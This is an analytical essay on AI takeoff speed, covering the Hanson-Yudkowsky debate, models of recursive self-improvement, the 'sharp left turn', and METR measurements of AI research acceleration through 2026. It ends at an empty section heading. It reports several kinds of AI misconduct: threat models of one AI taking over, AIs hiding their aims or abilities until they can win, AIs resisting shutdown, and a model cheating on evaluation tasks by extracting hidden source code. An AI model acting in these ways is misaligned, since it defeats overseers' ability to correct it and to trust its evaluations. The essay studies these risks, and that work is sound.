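Assuming 25-year generations, foragers' output doubled about once every 9,000 generations, farmers' output once every 36, and industrial output in less than one generation. AI could reverse this trend toward fewer generations per doubling. If an AI system can copy itself in an hour, there would be 336 AI generations per doubling even in an economy that doubles every two weeks. Hanson acknowledged that this reason depends on generation times and considered the other two more robust.

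Hanson's main example in the 2008 debate was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that nobody took over the world this way, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson attributed this to good tools needing thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. He made a similar argument in a later conversation with AI Impacts, saying that most innovation consists of many small steps and that, judging by citations, no academic field advances in large jumps.

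Yudkowsky found the comparison baffling because Engelbart's mouse did not make Engelbart's brain any better at inventing, whereas an AI could use its discoveries to improve its own ability to make more. The strength of this feedback depends on the returns to AI research, which is a separate question. Engelbart's failure does show that a brilliant team with a head start in a powerful technology can end up with very little of the world's wealth, but it is weaker evidence about a system that can do the thousands of small steps itself.

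### From shared gains to human control

Even if the gains spread widely among those who adopt a new mode, everyone else may get very little. Hanson's examples include farmers displacing hunters, and Western Europe as a whole gained considerably on the rest of the world. Competition among many groups of farmers did not keep hunters in control of their land. If AI systems are to people as farmers were to hunters, competition among a hundred AI firms would prevent a single winner but would not keep people in charge.

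A small lead also becomes much larger when the economy doubles in weeks. If one company grew for three months while its rivals did not, it would become about 1% larger with a 15-year doubling time, but would reach about 90 times its original size with a two-week doubling time. Hanson assumed that a lead lasts for a fixed fraction of a doubling time, so rivals catch up faster when the economy grows faster. That is plausible if AIs do the copying, but less so if rivals must wait for new factories or court rulings. A commenter on his post also objected that a firm can hide an AI's code on its own server, whereas neighbours could see how farmers farmed.

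Governments would face the same problem even if no company had a lead. With a two-week doubling time, the economy would grow about 90-fold between one set of quarterly statistics and the next. By the time a minister read the figures, they would describe an economy a tiny fraction of the size of the one she was trying to regulate. Hanson predicted in IEEE Spectrum that fast machine minds would take key positions of authority and that slow human committees and regulators would become marginal.

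In this picture, people's main protection is their property. Hanson expected owners of land and businesses to grow richer about as fast as the economy, so that even a small holding would support a comfortable life. He thought war between robots and humans was possible but unlikely, because wars mostly happen between separate nations and ethnic groups. Tall and short people trade with and marry each other, so neither group is likely to exterminate the other, and he expected robots that were well integrated into the economy to be similarly unlikely to exterminate us.

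Hanson was much less confident in laws that would restrict robots. He argued that without draconian global enforcement, the profits from cheap robots would create a huge black market. He could defend treating property differently by pointing out that a ban on robots hurts everyone who wants to use one, while secure property benefits every owner, perhaps including AIs that own things. But owners can respect one another's property and still take it from people too weak to defend theirs. Machines would also do much of the legal and administrative work that human owners relied on. People might keep their wealth because this was convenient for the machines, but they would have less control than if they could change the law.

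Hanson's argument is therefore strongest against the idea that a single project could take over unnoticed. It gives much less reason to think that ordinary people would still control society's direction after the economy had doubled a few dozen times, which would take little more than a year at his preferred rate.

### Yudkowsky's objection to trend lines

Yudkowsky objected to an earlier step in the argument. He argued that Hanson's curves describe what growth looked like but not what caused it. House prices rose for years and then fell, even though nothing fundamental about houses had changed. A growth trend should be even less reliable when its cause changes, and human thought has always been a main cause of economic growth.

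Yudkowsky's own example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. Human engineers produced that trend, and their brains ran at the same speed throughout. If machines that think a million times faster replaced the engineers, he would expect progress to speed up, whatever the trend had been, though he did not claim to know by how much. He accepted that one could reasonably extend Moore's law from 2008 to 2015, because the same kind of engineers would still be doing the work.

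Yudkowsky also questioned the choice of cases. He argued that putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI in one category called "singularity" comes very close to assuming the conclusion. Hanson replied that everyone has to understand new things using old concepts, and that thousands of researchers had tested the concepts of growth economics on many kinds of innovation. Yudkowsky's concepts, he said, were largely his own, and nobody had used them to explain a wide range of events. Hanson's complaint is fair, though researchers had tested the growth concepts only on economies in which people did the thinking.

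Hanson shared some of Yudkowsky's doubt that the series of growth modes would continue. When Yudkowsky asked, he put the chance that it would not continue roughly as before at 25% to 50%. Yet he put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and thought that Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%. If such a takeover would itself break the series, it accounts for less than 4% of the chance of a break on Hanson's lower estimate and less than 2% on his higher one. The growth record cannot support such a small share, because it contains no information about what happens when the pattern fails. For that, Hanson has to rely on his evidence that innovation comes in many small steps, and that evidence applies only if AI research continues to work as human research has.

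## The argument from an intelligence explosion

On the discontinuity view, AI research will break with Hanson's pattern of many small steps, because an AI that does the research could redesign itself. Past some threshold, the argument goes, each improvement would make the AI good enough at research to find the next one. The first project to cross the threshold would pull far ahead before rivals or governments could react. Its AI's aims would then determine what happens to everyone else, so the developers would have to get those aims right on the first attempt that matters.

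### Feeding intelligence back into itself

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) explained the threshold with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons. The reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies down if *k* is below 1. Enrico Fermi's team pulled out a control rod until *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. It grew so slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

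Yudkowsky used the uranium example to separate whether gains sustain themselves from how quickly an AI can reinvest them, not to claim that minds behave like uranium. An AI that has to wait for new chip factories reinvests over years, while one that rewrites its own code or rents more computers might do so within hours. The difference is large because an investment that grows by 0.1% an hour multiplies more than 6,000-fold in a year if the owner keeps reinvesting the gains.

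Yudkowsky called the opposite possibility an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose an AI's gain is only the base-10 logarithm of the work it puts in. A million units of work then yield a gain of six, and reinvesting those six units adds less than three millionths of a unit.

Yudkowsky's main evidence against a fizzle comes from fossils. Our ancestors took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. Sharply diminishing returns should have made the later step much slower. He acknowledged that nobody has measured how much intelligence each step added, so he also argued from the human brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. If better wiring had left little to gain from further intelligence, evolution could have shrunk the brain to save energy, but human brains grew to about four times the size of a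 chimpanzee's.

This is decent evidence that extra intelligence kept benefiting our ancestors. It is much weaker evidence about an AI that improves itself, because natural selection made the improvements and its task stayed roughly the same throughout. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection is very inefficient. A gene that raises fitness by 3% needs about 875 generations to spread through half a million individuals, and has only a 6% chance of spreading at all. He thought engineers should therefore find the same steps easier, but this does not establish how much easier, or whether the steps beyond human intelligence get harder.

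### When research speeds itself up

More recent work replaces *k* with *r*, which researchers can try to estimate from data. The number *r* is how many times software quality doubles when cumulative research doubles. If *S* is software quality and *C* is cumulative research, in suitable units, then *S* = *C*^*r*.

Now suppose that AIs do all the research and that better software lets them do proportionally more of it on the same computers. Research then accumulates at a rate equal to software quality, or d*C*/d*t* = *S*. To double *S*, the AIs must multiply *C* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the last. But the AIs also work twice as fast as they did one doubling ago. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or 2^((1−*r*)/*r*), times as long as the one before.

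| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes one month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | about 1,500 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 2.5 months |

The threshold is *r* = 1. Above it, each doubling comes faster than the last. If *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a month, all later doublings fit into about eight more months, after which software quality would be infinite. This is impossible, so the formula must fail before then. Below the threshold, progress keeps slowing but never stops, unlike a nuclear reaction, which dies out when *k* is below 1.

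Crossing the threshold also speeds up progress less than one might expect. Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times better, take 6.3 months at *r* = 1.2 and 10 months at *r* = 1. An *r* of 1.2 would produce a dramatic explosion only if it held for many more doublings.

### Estimates of *r*

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* covers several kinds of software, including chess programs, and notes that detailed records of software progress are rare. Its best data on AI concern computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared progress in several areas with growth in the number of researchers and concluded that software had probably improved fast enough to put *r* above 1. Epoch AI cautions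 that a simple model like this can sometimes overstate the case.

The most detailed estimate comes from the research group Forethought. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden started from the figure for computer vision and adjusted it five times:

| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: efficiency of training in computer vision | 1.4 |
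| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after training too | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would no longer grow | 3 |
| Researchers would have no new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements become scarcer by 2030 | 1.2 |

The result is close to the threshold, but the adjustments are large and depend heavily on judgement. Without the first adjustment, the result would be about 0.6, and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden gave a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and estimated a roughly 60% chance that progress would accelerate.

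They then simulated what would happen after an AI company replaced each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimated about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance of ten years of progress. Thirty years of progress in one year would require a radically new approach to AI. They said they had little faith in the exact numbers.

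Most of this speed comes from the switch to AI researchers rather than the feedback that follows. Davidson and Houlden assumed that the switch would make software progress about eight times as fast. Even if that pace never rose, a year would bring eight years of software progress. They count this as four years of AI progress overall, because software has produced about half of recent progress. They also assumed that AIs working in parallel would partly duplicate one another's work and share limited computing power. With their middle assumptions, the first few doublings after the switch each take about 97% as long as the one before, compared with 89% in the simple formula.

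They expected *r* to fall as software approaches the limits of what a given amount of computing power can do. If *r* starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to zero at the limit, progress stops accelerating about a sixth of the way there. They put the limit somewhere between a million and ten thousand trillion times the efficiency of the first fully automated researchers, a range too wide to be of much use. The progress they forecast is still startling, but it is much slower than the takeoff of days or seconds that Yudkowsky considered possible.

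### The computing power that research needs

One objection to an intelligence explosion is that AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which requires chips that more thinking alone can't supply. Eth and Davidson consider two versions of this objection: a fixed stock of computers limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI may take months. They reply that better algorithms have historically reduced the computation needed for both experiments and training runs, so the same computers could run more of them, and faster.

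How well this reply works depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. Davidson and Houlden assumed that it always can to some extent, so that unlimited thinking on fixed hardware would produce unlimited research. If experiments instead cap the rate of research, and better software does not raise the cap, total research grows by the same amount each month. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling of software quality would then take 1.78 times as long as the last, and no value of *r* would make progress accelerate.

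The direct evidence on this point is thin. In interviews that Davidson and Houlden cite, AI researchers guessed that they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. If they are right, they could replace many experiments with careful thought. But fully automated research would do 900 times as much thinking with the same computers, so each hour of human-speed thinking would have 1/900 of the computing power it has now, a much larger cut than the one the researchers were guessing about.

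### The gap between chimpanzees and humans

Ability can jump without self-improvement, and human evolution is the main example. According to Astral Codex Ten, the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The first made little difference to the world, but the second eventually led to writing, guns and spacecraft. If AI follows the same pattern, developers could enlarge their models many times with modest results, then enlarge them once more and get one that can take over the world.

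Even steady progress can look sudden from outside. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. The rate of growth never changes, but people cannot measure it and notice only its effects.

Christiano replied that chimpanzees are a poor guide because evolution was not selecting them for making technology, doing science or passing on knowledge. Simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could therefore have gone unused for millions of years. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales soar when it opens one, but a company that cared about sales would have done so at the start. AI developers are always looking for ways to make their systems more useful,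 so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more smoothly.

Yudkowsky accepted that developers who aim for general ability should get a different capability curve from evolution, which produced that ability by accident, but he saw no reason why the curve must be smooth. He said systems such as GPT-3 already had shallow generality across many subjects, without the depth of a chimpanzee's mind. Capability could therefore still jump when an AI acquires depth as well as breadth.

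Another explanation for the gap is culture. Chimpanzees start almost from scratch in each generation, while humans can build on what earlier generations wrote down. If most of our advantage came from gaining this ability, AI cannot make the same leap, because it already learns from human writing. Yudkowsky answered that humans may be only barely able to learn from earlier generations. We pass on skills slowly and badly, while AIs could copy a complete skill from one machine to another, or run thousands of copies of their best scientist.

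Christiano's reply is stronger on the question of suddenness. The chimpanzee case shows that intelligence can have sudden effects when nobody is looking for them, whereas AI companies spend heavily on looking. But they look hardest for abilities that customers pay for or tests measure. An ability that neither customers nor tests reveal, such as skill at manipulating people over months, could still grow unnoticed.

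### How a short lead could become decisive

Fast progress gives one project control only if its rivals fall further behind. Imagine two identical projects that share nothing, one of which starts a week earlier. If *r* is 0.8, the ratio of the leader's software quality to the rival's shrinks towards 1, and if *r* is exactly 1, the ratio stays the same. If *r* is 1.2, the ratio keeps growing, and it reaches 64 when the leader is a week from the date at which the formula gives infinite software quality. But real software has limits, so the rival would reach the same limit a week after the leader unless the leader used that week to stop it.

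Yudkowsky expected a leader to do that. He imagined an AI that solves protein folding, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email and uses them to build molecular factories. In this scenario, a seven-day lead would be enough to shut down or restrict every competitor. But most of the work happens in laboratories and factories, where thinking faster helps less, so the seven-day figure depends on those steps going very quickly.

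Projects also copy from one another. Yudkowsky pointed out that humans left chimpanzees behind partly because our genetic improvements could not spread to them, whereas China grew faster than Australia because it could import knowledge that others had produced. He expected AI projects to be more like separate species, mainly because he expected very high returns from self-improvement, but also because AI designs in 2013 were so different that projects could share little. The second reason has since weakened, because the leading companies now train broadly similar neural networks. A company could still keep a crucial improvement secret, at least until an employee left or somebody stole the code.

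Christiano also doubts that the leader would surprise anyone. He argues that an AI mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it. Companies already use AI to write research code, so the speed-up would begin long before full automation, and rivals would see it and invest. He thinks the feedback loop leads to runaway growth without a sudden jump.

Even if an intelligence explosion started visibly and gradually, governments might have too little time to act. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents a scenario in which the events of the last century happen ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. Human brains and official procedures would have worked no faster than they did.

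### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares describes how an AI's aims could go wrong during a jump in ability. He expects that one AI will eventually become able to master fields far from its training, such as physics, biotechnology and psychology, well enough to threaten the whole world. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and argues that the AI's abilities would carry over to the new situations but its alignment would not. He thinks self-improvement could cause the turn but need not, since humans overtook other animals without being able to redesign their own minds.

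Soares explains this difference by arguing that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate reasoning, because there is one world to reason about and mistakes have consequences. Good reasoning works for almost any aim, however, so nothing similar pushes an AI towards the particular aims its developers want. He imagines a company that trains its AI to let certain characters remove it from video games. The company concludes that the AI accepts being switched off. Once the AI understands its situation better, it notices that being switched off would prevent it from achieving whatever it wants, and it stops following the trained habit.

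A commenter on Soares's post questioned whether the two kinds of learning must happen at the same time. An AI might become an excellent scientist well before it pursues any goal persistently enough to resist being switched off. If so, people could use it for alignment research in the meantime. Soares's argument suggests that this period would be short but doesn't establish how long it would last.

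The idea is also hard to test in advance. Soares said that an AI's good answers to moral questions are little evidence either way, because he expected AIs to learn those answers as easily as any others. He admitted that sceptics might stay sceptical until it was too late, and called this an inconvenient feature of his view. He said that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. Perhaps AIs that reached certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn could too, he said, but he could not say which levels.

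### Evolution as a warning about training

Soares again uses human evolution as his main example, this time to make a claim about aims. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants. It gave them hunger and sexual desire, which helped them do so at the time, but not a wish to spread their genes. When their descendants became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, they invented condoms and kept enjoying good food. In the same way, an AI trained to please people could end up wanting things that were merely correlated with pleasing them during training.

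This analogy can hold even if the one about chimpanzees fails, because developers might increase an AI's abilities smoothly for ten years and still give it the wrong aims.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, reply that natural selection had far less access to human minds than developers have to a neural network. Selection could change only genes, which built a brain and a set of crude rewards, such as the pleasure of sweetness. Each brain then learned for decades from experiences that selection could not control. Developers train a network by adjusting all its connections directly, many thousands of times, and can inspect or change any of them later.

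Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have favored those who pursued it. But language models are trained on vast numbers of descriptions of what people want, so training can reinforce an aim that the model already represents to some extent.

These replies show that training need not fail as evolution did, but they do not show that it works. Developers can change every connection in a network without knowing which ones determine its goals. If one AI has the goal of helping people and another has the goal of getting good ratings from them, both may give the same answers throughout training, which would then not distinguish between them. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, also sets out the opposite case, that alignment carries over to new situations better than abilities do. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions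 about how much AIs will act on their own and how much people will supervise them. For example, one person may picture an AI that people correct every day, and another may picture one that spends a year teaching itself new sciences.

### The first critical attempt

Developers usually make technology safe by watching it fail and then fixing it. The discontinuity view holds that this method stops working at the point where an AI with bad aims could defeat every attempt to stop it. Before that point, such an AI can do only limited damage, and people can correct it. The first AI beyond that point is the first critical attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), comparing the AI to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot repair after launch.

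Soares does not think the technical problem is extraordinarily hard. In his 2022 post, he compared it to scientific problems that people have solved many times. He argued that it is dangerous because people probably have to master general intelligence before they have had much practice with generally intelligent machines. One of his test cases, taken from Yudkowsky, is to get an AI to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and then do nothing else. Copying the strawberries would show that the AI was capable and that people could direct it, and stopping would show that it did not resist the limits they set.

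The difference between the last safe attempt and the first critical one depends on how sudden the takeoff is. In a gradual takeoff, the AIs in the two attempts might be nearly the same, and years of experience with weaker systems would carry over. In a sharp takeoff, developers might have hardly any intermediate systems to practise on.

Gradual progress would not completely solve the problem, because the AI's opportunities could change faster than its abilities. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI with an IQ of 200 that wants to destroy humanity but needs an IQ of 800 to build the necessary weapon. If its IQ doubles every six months, its best plan is to behave well for a year. Its good record would then be very weak evidence of what it would do once it could win. This scenario requires an AI that already has bad aims and can hide them, and developers can look for both in weaker systems.

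There might also be several critical attempts. If ten projects each built an AI able to take over, and each had an independent 90% chance of getting its AI's aims right, the chance that all ten would succeed would be only 35%. But a single failure would be less dangerous if the other nine AIs could contain the tenth. Alignment on the first attempt is decisive mainly when one AI can overpower all the others.

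Even then, solving alignment might leave other problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* disputes the "all or nothing" view that people either fail to align AI and lose everything, or succeed and then use AI to solve their other problems. An aligned AI could help whoever controlled it seize power. People might also have to make some decisions, such as how to share power afterwards, before they had an aligned superintelligence to advise them.

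### Why selection would come second

Natural selection requires variants that keep reproducing at different rates. A project far ahead of every rival could end that process by deciding which AIs ran, and would become what Bostrom calls a singleton. Selection before the intelligence explosion could still influence which project won and what its AI was like. But if the winner kept firm control of its AI's copies, that AI's aims would shape the future more than the average character of the AI population.

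This conclusion holds only if the leader's advantage is large enough to stop everyone else. Yudkowsky also described a distributed explosion, in which many AIs trade improvements and none pulls far ahead. He noted that people would probably be left out, because nobody can install a new algorithm in a human brain. Competition would then continue among AIs far more capable than any person, and the traits that helped them spread would matter a lot.

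## Takeoff speed: how it is defined, measured and tied to control

Whether the most capable AI ends up with one project or with many depends partly on how fast takeoff is. But people use "fast" for four different things:

- **Calendar time** is how long takeoff lasts. Bostrom's scale, as AI Impacts sets it out, has a moderate takeoff of months or years between his fast and slow ones.
- **Continuity** is whether AI's abilities follow a trend or leap above it.
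- **The leader's margin** is how far the best project is ahead of its rivals.
- **Visibility** is how much of the change appears in economic output while it is happening.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) contrasted a small group's breakthrough with a continuous acceleration across the economy. This contrast combines all four. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* treats slowness and continuity separately, and there are good reasons to separate the other two as well.

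Takeoff can be fast but distributed. Suppose five laboratories' AIs all double in ability every month, and the slowest laboratory is a week behind the fastest. After a year, all five AIs are about 4,000 times as capable, but the leader is still only about 17% ahead. Takeoff can also be slow with one leader. If a country that makes nearly all the best chips improves its AI by 30% a year while everyone else manages 15%, the others will see its lead grow over 15 years until its AI is about six times as good as theirs.

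Whether progress is continuous is also a separate question from how long it takes. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was a jump, since earlier machines could not fly properly, but air travel took decades to change the economy. An AI that improved by 2% every day would improve smoothly and still be over 1,300 times better within a year.

### Christiano's test and Yudkowsky's objection

Christiano's test, a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling, measures visibility. A worked example in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that its output triples every year. If people's own output stays at 100, the economy grows like this:

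| Years until the one-year doubling begins | AI output | Total output | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 101 | 2% |
| 3 | 3.7 | 104 | 7% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 20% |
| 1 | 33 | 133 | 50% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 100% |

Output almost doubles over the four years, and ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. Takeoff is therefore slow by Christiano's test, even though growth rises from 2% to 100% in that time. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people. Apart from ordinary growth, total output would have risen by about an eighth over the previous four years, so takeoff would be fast. In this simple model, takeoff is fast if AI output grows more than threefold a year and slow if it grows less.

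Anyone can apply the test using published statistics, but only after takeoff, and Yudkowsky objects that people may not survive to do so. In his exchange with Christiano, he said he mainly expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI killed everyone within seconds. Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons why growth might stay ordinary until then. Governments can delay useful products, such as self-driving cars, until takeoff is over, and an AI that plans to take over might hide its abilities until it can win.

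Yudkowsky's example is vaccines, some of which scientists can already design in a day. Trials and approval take up most of the remaining time, so an AI that designed a vaccine in an hour would be a remarkable scientific achievement but add almost nothing to economic output. He also argued that smooth progress in an ability can produce a sudden change in behaviour. An AI that could hide 95% of its actions would behave well because people would still catch it, but one that could hide everything might misbehave immediately.

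The argument about regulation is weaker for software, which companies can usually sell without approval. If AI could do most office work, this should be visible in its sales well before self-driving cars become common. But Yudkowsky's objection holds even if AI is useful before takeoff, as long as a laboratory's AI improves faster than customers can adopt it. Economic output is therefore a poor warning of takeoff even for someone who expects steady progress, though the objection does not show that capability will jump.

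### From computing power to feedback loops

Tom Davidson's 2023 model tried to predict takeoff from the supply of computing power. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* explain that an AI's ability depends on "effective compute", the computing power used to train it multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. Better AI automates more tasks, which attracts more investment and speeds up research on chips and algorithms, leading to even better AI. The slides also distinguish how quickly AI improves from how quickly its effect on the world grows.

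Davidson measured takeoff from when AI could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to when it could do all of them. He gave about even odds that this would take less than three years, and about a 10% chance that it would take less than three months. When he measured from the automation of 20% of AI research instead, he gave about a 10% chance that takeoff would last less than a year. This starting point comes earlier because he expected AI research to be automated ahead of the rest of the economy. Two people with the same forecast can therefore disagree about whether takeoff is fast because they measure it from different starting points.

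Later models concentrate on how strongly AI research feeds back into itself. Davidson and Houlden's threshold *r* = 1 is one version. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, built a more general one, which can include bottlenecks in labour, data and computing power. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up while the number of human researchers and the computing power for training stay fixed. Their basic condition is

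*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

Here *a* is the percentage by which new algorithmic improvement rises when existing algorithms get 1% better and AI's research ability stays the same. It is usually well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. The other two numbers describe the feedback through AI: *b* is the percentage by which new improvement rises when AI becomes 1% more capable, and *c* is the percentage by which AI's capability rises when its algorithms get 1% better. As an invented example, if *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.8, the total is 0.8, and the growth rate falls over time. If AI became more useful to researchers and *b* rose to 0.9, the total would be 1.12, and growth would accelerate.

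A laboratory can also progress quickly without meeting the condition, for example by doubling its staff and computers every year. Conversely, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar model to argue that progress can start to amplify itself before anyone sees it accelerate. If feedback made each six-month development cycle 5% faster than the last, a laboratory would be only about 10% faster after a year, which would be hard to distinguish from luck.

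### Task length and capability scores

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, produces the most widely quoted measure of progress. It records how long software tasks take skilled people and estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) put this at 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and found that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR's previous set of tasks had given a doubling time of 109 days, so changing the tasks shortened the estimate by nearly a fifth, although the models were the same. The new tasks raised the estimated time horizon of GPT-5 by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%.

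The measure then reached its upper limit. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once a model completes almost every task, the results can't show whether its time horizon is 20 hours or 200. In May, METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

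Cheating created another problem in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup, and the measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. An exploit may take considerable skill without showing that the model could do the task as intended.

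METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added in their full title that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse when a task required judgement. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems that a computer marks automatically, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction is good.

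In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimated time horizons for everyday work from figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. He calculated that models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were about 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

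Part of this gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers on its tasks. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast, but dividing by ten would still leave a gap of three to four times. He also found that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted, which is harder to explain by a difference in timing. These findings are good evidence against reading a 16-hour time horizon as the ability to do any two days of office work. They are weaker evidence about the direction of progress, because they cover a few months at one company, and staff may give AI harder jobs as it improves.

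The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score, so it does not depend on one set of tasks. According to Epoch AI, the best public score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Naam reports that five points have corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon at 80% success. At 16 points a year, the time horizon would double about every four months, so the two measures agree. But both have the weakness of relying mostly on tasks with answers that are easy to check.

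### How much AI speeds up AI research

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that its model Claude led under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. At that point, Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling in the speed of its progress.

These two findings are compatible. In Clancy's model of research tasks, if AI did 26% of the work instantly and people divided the rest among themselves, progress would be only about 35% faster. But AI also helps with work that people lead, so the index cannot be converted into a speed.

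METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reached a higher estimate. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of it to AI, with great uncertainty. If so, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without the extra help from AI.

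Infobae also cautions that the index might exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow. Naam points out that some of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with the leaders. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding does not directly contradict METR, since money pays for researchers, data and experiments as well as training runs, but it makes the 80% figure less certain.

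Unreleased models account for some of the disagreement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a one-time jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. The internal models make that reading much harder to defend. But outsiders cannot check the internal models, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

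In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, a much larger gain than the company's progress showed. METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the number were right, a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments, reviews and training runs.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that such gains can sustain themselves only if each additional point on the Epoch index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports, they estimate a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. At that rate, ten points would make research about 2.4 times as productive, short of the roughly fourfold increase needed. They call the calculation rough and add that the gain per point has been rising. In a METR note on the paper, two of them say they cannot rule out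 a long and rapid acceleration, because they do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming.

The findings that the pace doubled and that feedback is below the threshold can therefore both be right. Anthropic's staff and computers did not stay fixed while its progress sped up. AI may have made research considerably faster without yet being able to sustain the acceleration alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise says that AI speeds up the company's work but cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people.

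Evidence of a change in speed also arrives late. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it separated whether the model would speed up Anthropic's research from whether AI had already sped up the research that produced it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date, which is long enough for time horizons to nearly double.

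### The leader's margin

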